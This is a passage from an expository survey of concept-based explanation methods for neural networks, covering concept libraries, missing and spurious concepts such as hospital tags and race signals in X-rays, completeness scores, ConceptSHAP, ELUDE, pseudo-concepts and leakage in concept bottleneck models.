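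- Some practically repeat the name of the class. One model in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) wrongly labelled a picture "barbershop" because of a high score for "a sign that says barbershop", although the picture contained no such sign.

*CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares concept lists written by language models with general, predefined ones. With four image networks, the predefined lists gave accuracies 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points higher. The paper says lists written by language models introduce spurious correlations and invented associations.

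However, high accuracy doesn't show that a list of concepts is good. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* replaced all the concept names in a bird classifier with random phrases such as "bird pizza". The classifier could still identify some birds correctly from only one or two of these "concepts". An automatic labelling system had looked for each phrase only in pictures of the species the phrase was assigned to, so the label revealed the species whatever the phrase meant.

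Such systems also choose the examples, by deciding which pictures contain each concept. Debole and colleagues tested this step separately by giving bottleneck models concept lists written by experts, but labels from models trained on pictures and text. On some tasks these labels differed considerably from the experts' labels, and many classifiers gave correct answers using low-quality concepts. A user with a sensible concept list and an accurate classifier could therefore still be wrong about what the concept scores represent.

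In *S²COPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026) try to make the list of concepts depend more on the pictures and less on the class names. A model that accepts both pictures and text writes several descriptions of each picture. CLIP then scores how well each description fits that picture compared with others, and they train the first model to prefer higher-scoring descriptions. The method needs no class names or concept labels.

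Xiang and colleagues applied the resulting model to photographs of skin lesions in which coloured calibration patches appeared mostly next to benign lesions. The model listed the patches as a concept, although nobody had asked about them. They used this concept to find and remove the affected training pictures, then retrained the final classifier. Its error rate on malignant lesions with patches fell from 74.9% to 59.9%, so it still misclassified most of them. The method had also missed about 17% of the pictures with patches. A person still had to recognise that the patches were irrelevant to the diagnosis, which is easier for a coloured patch than for a feature of the skin.

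## Why a model can rely on concepts that no library contains

Nobody had listed coloured patches as a concept for the skin lesion classifier, but it had learned to treat them as a sign of a benign lesion. Training encouraged this. It adjusts a network's parameters $\theta$ to make the total error on the training data as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

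Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is its label, $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's output and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong output. Concepts don't appear in this formula. Any pattern that predicts the labels can lower the total, even if no one has noticed or named it.

A concept library can lack such a pattern because nobody thought to list it, it was too rare for anyone to label, people cannot perceive it, or no word exists for it.

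### Concepts that nobody listed or labelled

People who choose concepts can easily overlook the hospital where a patient had an X-ray. *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, a review of bias in medical AI, describes models for detecting COVID-19 and pneumonia that had learned to recognise which institution an X-ray came from. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a model for hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. If one hospital treats sicker patients than another, recognising the hospital helps to predict the disease. But a doctor who lists concepts for pneumonia will probably think only of signs in the lungs. Once someone suspects that a model relies on the hospital, they can easily add it as a concept, because patient records supply the labels.

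People are less likely to think of other missing concepts. In *SegDiscover*, Huang, Chen and Rudin (2022) give the example of the piece of wall between a vent and a door. They point out that people who define concepts by hand favour things that are useful and easy to name, such as chairs and tables.

A library can lack a rare concept even if someone thinks of including it. If a concept appears in one picture in 2,000, a training set of a million pictures contains about 500 examples, which may be enough for a network to learn it. A probe dataset of 10,000 pictures, about the size of Pascal, contains about five, too few for Ramaswamy and colleagues' test of learnability.

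*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) left out Native American patients because there were too few to analyse, so nobody could use the study's labels to test how a model treats this group. This shows how a concept can go unlabelled because it is rare, but not that a model relied on the missing concept. There seems to be no documented case of a model doing so, perhaps because demonstrating it would require the missing labels.

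### Race in X-rays

Radiologists widely believe that it is almost impossible to tell a patient's race from a medical image. Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict self-reported race from chest X-rays. They measured the networks' success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a network ranks a random patient from a group above a random patient from outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. They also tested whether known differences between groups could explain the result. The table shows the values for Black patients.

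| Information used to predict race | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| Body-mass index | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Disease labels | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| Chest X-ray with the brightest areas (mainly bone) clipped | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Chest X-ray, after training on data balanced for disease | 0.75 |

None of the suspected explanations is nearly as predictive as the X-rays. The last row is harder to interpret because the networks may have relied partly on signs of disease, or the balanced dataset may have been too small to train them well.

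The signal was also hard to locate. In most cases, one ninth of the picture was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole. Gichoya and colleagues then filtered out gradual changes in brightness, leaving only fine detail. Networks trained on these filtered pictures still recognised race, even when the radiologists could no longer tell they were X-rays. The team could not isolate any image feature responsible.

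A user could still add "race" to a concept library, because the word exists and patient records supply the labels. But the library would lack the visual feature that reveals race, and nobody could pick out examples of that feature by eye or edit it out of a picture.

The team trained these networks to predict race, so the results show that the images contain information about race, but not that a network trained for diagnosis uses it. *Reading Race*, the study's preprint (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), comes closer to testing this. The team trained a network to detect disease, froze everything except its last layer, and replaced that layer with a new one trained to predict race. The AUC was 0.86, so the features learned for diagnosis contained information about race, but this still doesn't show that the network used that information to detect disease.

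Later studies give some evidence that models use demographic information when making diagnoses. MIT News (2024) reported a study in which the models that predicted demographic groups most accurately also had the largest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups. The researchers suggested that the models may be using "demographic shortcuts". This is a correlation across models, though, so some other difference between them could explain it. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) is closer to an intervention. It found that the way X-rays are taken affects how well a network recognises race, and that reducing the influence of these acquisition factors also reduced bias in missed diagnoses.

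Studies of other kinds of image have partly traced the signal to familiar things:

- In ultrasound videos of the heart, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted age and sex well, but race much less accurately. The race predictions did not carry over well to other institutions and seemed to depend on known confounders.
- In magnetic resonance images of the heart, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that networks predicted race very accurately, but mostly from outside the heart, for example from fat under the skin and from image artefacts. They remained accurate when the researchers removed the heart from the pictures.

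Neither result explains how models predict race from chest X-rays, where Gichoya and colleagues found no single region that mattered. But both suggest that a signal people seem unable to perceive may consist partly of visible features that nobody had connected with race.

### Chess concepts without a name

Chess has examples of concepts that people have no word for. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that probes could accurately read many human chess concepts from its network.

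Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players did not have. They searched AlphaZero's internal representations without deciding in advance what to look for, and kept candidates that were both new and teachable. These candidates had no names, so the team represented each one by puzzles paired with their solutions. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, attempted such puzzles before and after a learning phase, and all four improved.

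Schut and colleagues describe this human study as preliminary and small. With four players, it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the new concepts rather than from practice with this kind of puzzle. The search also kept only teachable concepts, so the result can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people couldn't learn.

TCAV can in principle test a concept that has no name, because a CAV needs only examples. A user could collect positions that illustrate an unnamed chess concept, but someone would first have to find the concept.

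### What an omission does to the other scores

As with the doctor classifier, leaving out a concept can also distort the scores of those that remain. Suppose a model's output is

$$y = 0.3\,c + 0.7\,u$$

where $c$ is a listed concept and $u$ an unlisted one, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. If $u$ is present in 80% of inputs with $c$ and 20% of those without it, the average output is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86 with $c$ and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 without it. A regression with $c$ as its only concept therefore gives it a weight of 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72, more than twice the correct value. In general, the weight is

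$$0.3 + 0.7\,\big[P(u = 1 \mid c = 1) - P(u = 1 \mid c = 0)\big]$$

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. The table compares three cases, assuming that half of the inputs contain $c$ and half contain $u$. The last column is the share of the output's variance that the regression accounts for.

| Inputs with $c$ that contain $u$ | Inputs without $c$ that contain $u$ | Weight of $c$ | Variation accounted for |
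|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.72 | 62% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.30 | 16% |
| 20% | 80% | −0.12 | 4% |

In the second row, $c$ and $u$ are independent and the weight of $c$ is correct, but the explanation is badly incomplete because it omits $u$, which has the larger effect. In the third row, the weight has the wrong sign, so $c$ seems to lower an output that it actually raises.

The regression in the first row fits best, although its weight on $c$ is much too high. Because $c$ often occurs together with $u$, it can stand in for $u$, which hides the omission. When the two are independent, the poor fit at least suggests that something is missing. The completeness score builds on this idea.

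Intervening on $c$ would remove the distortion, because adding $c$ to an input without changing $u$ raises the output by 0.3 in all three cases. But this test gives no information about $u$, and neither does any other test that changes only listed concepts one at a time. A TCAV test with an accurate CAV for $c$ would give a score of 1, because a step towards $c$ always raises the output. The score would also be 1 if the weight of $u$ were 0 or 7.

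### When the user does not know what to look for

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations can reveal that a model relies on a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection with the task. To be certain that a model relied on such a signal, they added one themselves: a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. The images were pictures of dogs, knee X-rays, and hand X-rays used to predict a child's stage of bone development. For example, they pasted the tag onto every hand X-ray in the "pre-puberty" class of the training data.

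They then checked whether the model had learned the signal. They took untagged pictures that the model had assigned to other classes, added the tag, and counted how many switched to "pre-puberty". If more than 85% switched, they called the model spurious. They called a model normal if fewer than 10% switched for each of the three signals and every class.

The explanations came from TCAV, four saliency-map methods, and a method that finds the training pictures that most influenced a prediction. For TCAV on the hand X-rays, the ordinary concepts were six parts of the hand that radiologists inspect, such as the wrist and finger joints. A radiologist had marked these parts in the example pictures.

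When Adebayo and colleagues tested the tag or the stripes as concepts, TCAV showed that the spurious models relied on them. It had difficulty detecting reliance on the blur, even when they tested for it. When they looked only at the ordinary concepts, a statistical test found no significant difference between the scores of spurious and normal models. This doesn't prove that there is no difference, but it is the expected result, because a model can respond strongly to a hospital tag and still react to the wrist in the usual direction.

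TCAV did have one advantage over the saliency maps. They often highlighted the tag even when the model ignored it, and TCAV did not make this error.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants saw a dog breed classifier with one kind of explanation or none, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend using it. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings.

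| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, no explanation led people to reject the spurious model. TCAV and the saliency maps lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, so they may have raised some doubts, but 3 is the middle of the scale. Only people who had both TCAV scores and a warning rejected the model. People who got the warning without an explanation still gave it a 4.

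*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to measure whether explanations reveal unknown signals, and concludes that some explanations may do so. Some of Adebayo and colleagues' own figures are consistent with this view. On hand X-rays without the tag, three of the four saliency methods produced maps for the spurious model that were only weakly similar to those for the normal model (0.35 to 0.39, where 1 means identical). The spurious model's maps may therefore contain traces of the problem. But a user who has only that model can't make this comparison, and may not notice anything unusual.

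### Naming features after finding them

A missing concept is a less serious problem if people can usually name it once someone points it out. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) provide the best support for this view in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*. They trained an image generator alongside a medical classifier, so that the generator learned to reproduce whatever the classifier responded to. They then varied the generator's internal settings one at a time to find those that most changed the classifier's prediction. A panel of doctors, social scientists and engineers compared pairs of pictures with more and less of each feature and tried to describe the difference.

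Many of the features were familiar. A classifier for cataracts responded to the spoke-shaped clouding that doctors look for, and a classifier for smoking responded to widened veins in the retina. Others were easy to recognise but unexpected. A classifier that detected low haemoglobin from photographs of eyes responded to eyeliner, which few people would have put on a list of concepts for anaemia. The panel reasoned that low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age, so make-up helps to predict it.

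Lang and colleagues also studied race in chest X-rays. Their classifier was more likely to predict that a patient was Black if the bones stood out more, if the upper lungs had less volume, or if the collarbones were lower relative to the top of the lungs. This suggests that some of the signal Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate can be described.

The classifier probably relies on other signals too. Gichoya and colleagues' networks still recognised race after the team clipped the brightest areas of the images. This should have removed much of the information about bone, although the team could not rule out that some remained. And a setting that noticeably changes the prediction for some images may account for only a small part of the classifier's accuracy.

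A feature's role may also remain unclear after the panel has named it. The panel first thought that the position of the collarbones might reflect how hospitals take X-rays of patients in bed. But since Black patients have higher hospitalisation rates, this explanation predicted the opposite of what the classifier did. The panel suggested that the unusual mix of patients in the training data might be responsible, and called for further investigation. The generator may also change more than one feature at once, so the panel might name the most visible change and miss the one that affects the classifier.

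Sometimes the experts could see that a picture had changed but could not clearly describe the change. Lang and colleagues don't report how often this happened, so their study doesn't show what share of important features people can name. Published examples probably make that share look too high, because features with names are easier to report.

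## Measuring what a concept set leaves out

It may be possible to estimate how much a library's missing concepts matter even if nobody can name them. If the library covers everything the model responds to, the concepts' scores for an input should be enough to predict the model's answer. The less accurate these predictions are, the more the library seems to be missing. Yeh and colleagues measure this with a completeness score. They point out that ten concepts can all have high TCAV scores and still be far from sufficient for understanding the model's predictions.

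### The completeness score

As before, split the network into a part $g$ that computes the activations and a part $h$ that turns them into class scores. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each of the $m$ concepts, take the dot product of its vector (such as a CAV) with the activations. A high value means that the input resembles the concept. Set values below a threshold to zero, since a low value only shows that it doesn't. Call the resulting list of concept scores $s(x)$.
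2. Train a second network, the decoder $d$, to turn the concept scores back into a full set of activations.
3. Feed these rebuilt activations to $h$ and count how often it gives the right label.
4. Compare this accuracy with the network's normal accuracy, after subtracting from both the accuracy of random guessing.

In symbols, the completeness score is

$$\eta(c_1, \dots, c_m) = \frac{\sup_d P\big[\,y = \arg\max_k h_k(d(s(x)))\,\big] - a_r}{P\big[\,y = \arg\max_k h_k(g(x))\,\big] - a_r}$$

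Here $y$ is the true label, and $\arg\max_k$ picks the class with the highest score. $\sup_d$ is the best result that any decoder can achieve, and $a_r$ is the accuracy of guessing.

Suppose a network sorts pictures into ten equally common classes, so guessing is right 10% of the time. The network is right 90% of the time normally, and 50% of the time when it uses only the concept scores. The completeness score is (0.5 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.5, so the concepts recover half of the network's accuracy above chance. Without subtracting the 10% for guessing, a useless set of concepts would score 0.1/0.9 = 0.11.

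Published scores are often high. Yeh and colleagues extracted four concepts from a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and these scored 0.97. *CEBaB* (2022), the source of the restaurant reviews described earlier, reports more than 0.9 for just four labelled concepts (food, service, ambiance and noise) in every model it examined.

### When one concept is missing

A set that lacks only one concept can score 0. Yeh and colleagues show this with a model that computes the exclusive or (XOR) of $m$ concepts, which is 1 if an odd number of them are present and 0 otherwise. Each concept is present with probability 1/2, independently of the others. Someone who knows which concepts are present can calculate the output, so the full set scores 1. If one concept is unknown, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the others are, so the score drops to 0, however many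 concepts the model uses.

A score of 0 therefore doesn't mean that the listed concepts are irrelevant, since this model uses every one of them. Ranking concepts one at a time can also be misleading, because each concept scores 0 by itself. If we start from an empty set and keep adding the most helpful concept, we would have no reason to continue, because the score stays at 0 until we add the last one. If we start from the full set, removing any one concept drops the score to 0.

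TCAV does no better here. If each concept is coded as +1 or −1, the output can be written as the product of all the concepts, which carries the same information. The derivative with respect to one concept is then the product of the others, which is positive for half of the inputs in each class. Every concept therefore gets a TCAV score of 0.5, the value expected for a concept with no influence.

Few networks are likely to compute anything this extreme, but the effect of one concept often depends on which others are present. A bed might count towards "bedroom" in most photographs but towards "furniture shop" if there are price tags.

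### Dividing the credit with ConceptSHAP

To rank concepts that work together, Yeh and colleagues divide the completeness score among them with a method they call ConceptSHAP. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. Imagine adding the concepts to an empty set in random order and recording how much the score rises when concept $i$ joins. The share of concept $i$ is the average rise over all possible orders:

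$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{c_i\}} \frac{(m - |S| - 1)!\;|S|!}{m!}\,\big[\eta(S \cup \{c_i\}) - \eta(S)\big]$$

Here $C$ is the full set of concepts, $S$ is the set already present when concept $i$ is added, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the concepts in $S$ come before $i$. In an XOR of ten concepts, the score jumps from 0 to 1 when the last concept is added. Each concept comes last in a tenth of the orders, so each gets 0.1.

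The shares add up to the completeness of the whole set, and a concept that never adds anything gets 0. However, a concept's share depends on the other concepts in the set. If "bed" alone scores 0.6 and someone adds "mattress", which carries exactly the same information, each gets 0.3, although the model has not changed.

A concept with a large share does not necessarily have a large effect on the output. In the film reviews, one concept consisted of direct criticism ("worst", "awful") and another of milder negative phrases. Yeh and colleagues added a few typical phrases for each concept to the end of every test review. The direct criticism lowered the average score for "positive" from 0.516 to 0.103, while the milder phrases lowered it only to 0.364. Yet the milder concept had the larger ConceptSHAP value, 0.306 compared with 0.280. Yeh and colleagues suggest that it helps with weakly negative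 reviews that the other concept misses. The method's poor ranking on LIBERTy's disease data, described earlier, is another example.

### Labels, decoders and random directions

The completeness score is flawed by definition. Yeh and colleagues describe it as a measure of how well the concept scores can be used to recover the model's prediction, but the formula compares the answers decoded from those scores with the true labels. Suppose a model with two equally common classes is wrong about 20 of 100 pictures, and the decoded answers are wrong about 20 different ones. Both are 80% accurate, so the completeness score is 1, but they agree on only 60 pictures. The concepts may therefore be useful for predicting the true labels but much less useful for predicting this model's answers, including its mistakes.

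The later paper *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models* (2023) uses the formula with the true label but interprets the result as consistency with the model. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024), Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues replace the true label with the model's output. They argue that if we want to know how a person's profession affects a model's loan decisions, it doesn't matter whether the person later repaid the loan.

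The decoder can also distort the score. Yeh and colleagues pass the rebuilt activations through $h$ partly so that the score reflects the network's structure. But if the decoder is flexible enough, $h$ hardly matters. For any class that $h$ can output, some activations produce that output, and the decoder can learn to generate them whenever the concept scores indicate that class. The numerator then measures how well any classifier could predict the label from the concept scores, regardless of how the network uses them. Yeh and colleagues use a decoder with 500 hidden units, which is quite flexible, though far from unlimited.

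Each score the decoder receives can also take many values, so it carries more information than whether a concept is present. Image networks have a separate score for each position in the picture, so ten concepts on a 7 by 7 grid give 490 numbers. These can reveal the layout of a scene even if no concept describes that layout.

Even random directions, none of which means anything, can reach a completeness score of 1 if we skip the threshold. In a layer with 512 units, the dot products with 512 such directions are almost always enough to recalculate the activations exactly.

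Far fewer random concept vectors may be enough in practice. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) examined models that project a trained network's activations onto concept vectors and classify the result. It replaced the learned vectors with the same number of random ones on bird pictures, small photographs of everyday objects, and the artificial shapes of the Elements dataset. Models with learned vectors were only marginally more accurate. As the number of random vectors grew, accuracy approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck. *Concept Flow Models* also found that ordinary bottleneck models can gain accuracy from random concepts, and that arranging the concepts in a hierarchy limits the gain.

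Both papers measured task accuracy, and there seems to be no published test of the completeness score itself with random directions. But the score's numerator is also an accuracy, so the problem very probably affects it too. Anyone who reports a completeness score could also report the score for the same number of random directions.

A high score also doesn't single out one explanation. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), GPT-3 wrote the concept list for the same classification task twice. The resulting models had accuracies of 71.95% and 71.89%, but the concepts and weights behind their decisions could be quite different.

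### A complete concept that the model ignores

Even with the model's output in place of the true label, and with no decoder to worry about, the completeness score measures correlation. Feng and colleagues make this easy to see by working out the accuracy term for one concept $c$ and a model $h$ that both take only the values +1 and −1:

$$S = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{\ell = \pm 1} \big|\,\mathbb{E}[h(x) \mid c(x) = \ell]\,\big| \; P(c(x) = \ell)$$

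The best way to predict the output from the concept is to pick the more common output for each concept value. If the average output is 0.8 when the concept is present, the output is +1 in 90% of those cases and −1 in 10%, so predicting +1 is right 90% of the time. The formula averages this accuracy over the two values of the concept.

The formula applies exactly to the coloured bars. Half of the bars are horizontal, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical bars are red, and the network uses only orientation. The average output is +0.8 for red bars and −0.8 for green ones, so $S = 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.9$. Chance agreement is 0.5 and the model's agreement with itself is 1, so colour gets a completeness score of (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8, even though the network ignores it.

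Like the regression behind the bedroom list, the formula uses only the network's outputs and the concept labels. It therefore gives the same result for a network that uses colour and one that uses orientation if their outputs match on these bars.

Feng and colleagues say that the completeness score measures whether a concept is sufficient for a prediction. This is true if "sufficient" means that knowing the concept is enough to guess the output. Canizales and colleagues use the word in a stronger sense, to mean that erasing the other concepts doesn't change the prediction. A user who reads a completeness score in this stronger sense will think that redness alone can make the network answer "horizontal".

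The score can therefore be high even when a concept is missing, if a listed concept usually occurs with it, as in the earlier calculation where a listed concept received most of an unlisted one's weight. A low score is more informative because it shows that the measured concept scores don't contain enough information to reproduce the network's accuracy. But the cause may be poor concept vectors or too little data for the decoder, rather than a missing concept.

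### Keeping the unexplained part

Some methods include the unexplained part in the explanation. Interpretable basis decomposition, which describes a class's weights as a combination of concept vectors, comes from Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*. They write the decomposition with a residual $r$, which makes it exact:

$$w_k = a_1 c_1 + \dots + a_n c_n + r$$

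Multiplying both sides by a picture's activations splits its class score into a contribution from each concept and one from the residual. For a picture of a topiary garden, the largest contributions came from hedge (21.0%), palm (7.6%) and tail (6.6%). Four more concepts brought the total to 54%, and the residual made up the other 46%.

For a network trained on scenes and a set of 660 concepts, the average residual was 65.9%. Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that the concepts don't explain most of the network's behaviour. They add that even a very large set of concepts might not bring the residual to zero, because decisions may depend on features that match no natural human concept.

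Part of the residual, though, comes from the method's own rules, which allow only a few concepts per class and no negative weights. If the absence of sky counts towards "bathroom", that influence ends up in the residual even though "sky" is in the library.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *ELUDE*, allow negative weights and fit the explanation to the network's answers rather than the true labels. They first predict these answers from concept labels alone, with a penalty that keeps the list of concepts short. They then freeze the concept weights and add a small number of unlabelled features, which are combinations of the network's activations chosen to account for what the concept labels could not predict. If they fitted both parts together, the unlabelled features could copy the network's last layer and make the concepts unnecessary.

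The table gives the percentage of the network's answers that the explanation reproduces. The ceiling is the upper limit set by a retrained last layer, as in the earlier comparison of probe datasets.

| Task | Ceiling | Concepts only | With unlabelled features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor or outdoor | 97.7 | 95.7 | not needed |
| 16 categories of scene | 78.0 | 46.2 | over 70 with 4, over 75 with 8 |

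Six concepts (sky, floor, tree, wall, building and ceiling) were enough for the indoor-outdoor task. With 16 categories, concepts alone left a large share of the network's answers unexplained, and the average hides large differences between categories. The explanation reproduced 99.0% of the network's "home or hotel" answers but none of its answers for seven other categories. ELUDE's percentages also don't correct for chance agreement, so an explanation that always predicted "home or hotel" would count as correct on every picture the network put in that category.

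Ramaswamy and colleagues applied the same method to a concept bottleneck model for bird species. An explanation using the true concept labels reproduced only 29.4% of the model's answers, hardly more than the 26.6% for an ordinary network trained on the same birds. The bottleneck model calculates its answers from its concept scores, so those scores must contain much more information than the labels. Adding eight unlabelled features to the explanation raised the share of answers it reproduced to over 80%.

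The unlabelled features can also help users find missing concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues looked at the pictures in which each feature was strongest or weakest and found groups such as castle-like buildings, people eating and bowling alleys. A user could label these and add them to the library. The researchers warn that the unexplained part may be important even if it has few dimensions. For the 16 categories, four unlabelled features accounted for about a quarter of all the network's answers.

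### Pseudo-concepts

ELUDE measures how much the concepts leave unexplained, but it doesn't correct the weights of the labelled concepts. *MCCE* (Gao and Chen, 2024) tries to correct them by adding "pseudo-concepts", which stand in for concepts that nobody has labelled. The method assumes that a linear model with the complete set of concepts would explain the output perfectly. It also assumes that a numerical representation of the input, such as a language model's last hidden state, contains all the information about every concept, labelled or not.

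Let $H$ hold this representation, with one row per text, and let $C$ hold the labels of the listed concepts. The pseudo-concepts are what remains of $H$ after removing everything that a linear model can predict from $C$:

$$C_{\text{pseudo}} = (I - P)H, \qquad P = C(C^\top C)^{-1}C^\top$$

The pseudo-concepts are orthogonal to the listed concepts, meaning that the two sets have no linear relation in the data. Gao and Chen then fit a linear model to the output using both sets together.

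MCCE was tested on the restaurant reviews by hiding one or two of the four concepts and comparing the estimated effects of the others with the effects of human edits. The table shows the error with two concepts hidden (lower is better). The causal proxy model is a network that, unlike MCCE, needs pairs of original and edited reviews for training.

| Model explained | Listed concepts only | MCCE | Causal proxy model |
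|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.29 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| RoBERTa | 1.30 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

With one concept hidden, BERT's error was 1.10 using only the listed concepts and 0.99 using MCCE. Gao and Chen conclude that pseudo-concepts reduce the bias from missing concepts, but note that they tested only one dataset.

The mathematics does not support this conclusion for the weights themselves. Adding variables that are orthogonal to the existing ones never changes the existing weights in a least-squares fit. Take the earlier model $y = 0.3c + 0.7u$, where the unlisted concept $u$ is present in 80% of inputs with $c$ and 20% of those without it. The best prediction of $u$ from $c$ is $0.2 + 0.6c$. Let $e$ be the difference between $u$ and this prediction, which is what a pseudo-concept can capture. Then

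$$y = 0.3c + 0.7(0.2 + 0.6c + e) = 0.14 + 0.72c + 0.7e$$

The explanation now fits perfectly, but the weight of $c$ is still 0.72 instead of 0.3. The pseudo-concepts are designed to be orthogonal to $c$, so they can't capture the part of $u$ that is aligned with $c$.

MCCE's errors can still be lower because both methods estimate an effect by predicting the output after the change and subtracting the model's actual output before it. For an input with neither concept, the actual output is 0. A regression on $c$ alone predicts 0.86 after adding $c$, so it estimates an effect of 0.86. For an input that already has $u$, the prediction is the same but the actual output is 0.7, so the estimate is 0.16.

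If the pseudo-concepts keep their values when $c$ changes, MCCE estimates 0.72 for both inputs. Over all inputs without $c$, its average error is 0.42, compared with 0.48 for the regression. MCCE has the lower error because it predicts each output better, but the estimated effect is still more than twice the true one.

### Adding more concepts

In a later review, Yeh and colleagues suggest labelling more concepts if the completeness score is too low. *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026) shows that even when the score is high, the remaining gap can reveal a specific missing concept. Its concepts had an adapted completeness score of 0.92 for rotated handwritten digits. The concept scores and the full representation disagreed most often over 4s and 7s, in 108 pictures. The concept labels were based on 7s having a diagonal stroke, but many people write that stroke almost vertically,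 which makes the 7 resemble an open-topped 4. One dimension of the representation separated open-topped from closed-topped 4s, a difference that no concept on the list described.

But a longer list is harder to use. People did worse on the recognition test by Ramaswamy and colleagues when the list was longer. The test was part of a study of 125 people recruited online, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Each person saw ten photographs with one kind of explanation: 8, 16 or 32 concepts, or ten example pictures for each class. Participants given concepts ticked the ones they saw in each photograph. A program added up the weights of the ticked concepts for four scene classes, and participants then chose the class they thought the model had predicted.

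| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Model's output predicted | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example pictures | no such task | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

For the concept explanations, Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated each person's predictions from the concepts they ticked, taking the class with the highest total. They chose only photographs for which the correct ticks lead to the model's answer, so someone who recognised every concept would have scored 100%. The explanations were complete for these photographs, but people still got over a third of the answers wrong because they missed concepts or saw ones that weren't there. If we apply the completeness formula to the eight-concept group, with 25% as the accuracy of guessing, we get (0.648 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25)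 = 0.53.

The small advantage of eight concepts over example pictures may be due to chance. The standard deviations are 23.9 and 30.2 points, so if the four groups were equally large, the advantage would be smaller than its standard error of about 7 points. The fall in recognition between 8 and 32 concepts is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32 concepts. Their evidence for this limit is mainly the fall in recognition and people's preferences. 82% of people chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. Predictions were about equally accurate with 8 and 32 concepts. They also point out that developers looking for faults in a model might accept a longer list than the public would.

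Most libraries are much larger than this. One compromise is to keep a large library and show only the most important concepts for each prediction, but the completeness score then applies to the whole library, not to the concepts shown. In *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023), for example, ICE needed 142 concepts to reach a completeness score of 0.5, and the explanation printed for a golden retriever picture shows six of them.

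## Hidden information in models built on named concepts

A concept bottleneck model calculates the label from its concept scores alone, so those scores cause the label by construction. But Ramaswamy and colleagues' test of a bird classifier showed that the scores can contain much more information than the true concept labels, so the named concepts may not fully explain the model's output.

A concept score can take many values, so it can carry more information than a yes-or-no label. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines a representation as sufficient if it keeps all the information about a concept, and minimal if it keeps nothing else. Ordinary training pushes the scores towards being sufficient, but nothing in it makes them minimal, so they can carry extra information, which is called leakage.

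### A score with two meanings

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsies. The model uses concepts such as tumour grade, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of its concepts.

In a simplified version, "high grade" is the only concept and half of the tumours have it. Half of the high-grade tumours have spread, and only those patients need a certain drug. Suppose the picture contains some sign of the spread. The model could then give these scores:

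| Tumour | Score for "high grade" | Needs the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Low grade | 0.01 | no |
| High grade, not spread | 0.90 | no |
| High grade, spread | 0.99 | yes |

Scores of 0.90 and 0.99 both mean "present", so the concept predictions are all correct. But suppose the label layer computes $100(s - 0.945)$ from the score $s$ and converts the result to a probability with the logistic function. A score of 0.90 then gives a 1% probability of needing the drug, and 0.99 gives 99%. The layer is using information about the spread of the cancer that is hidden in a score named "high grade".

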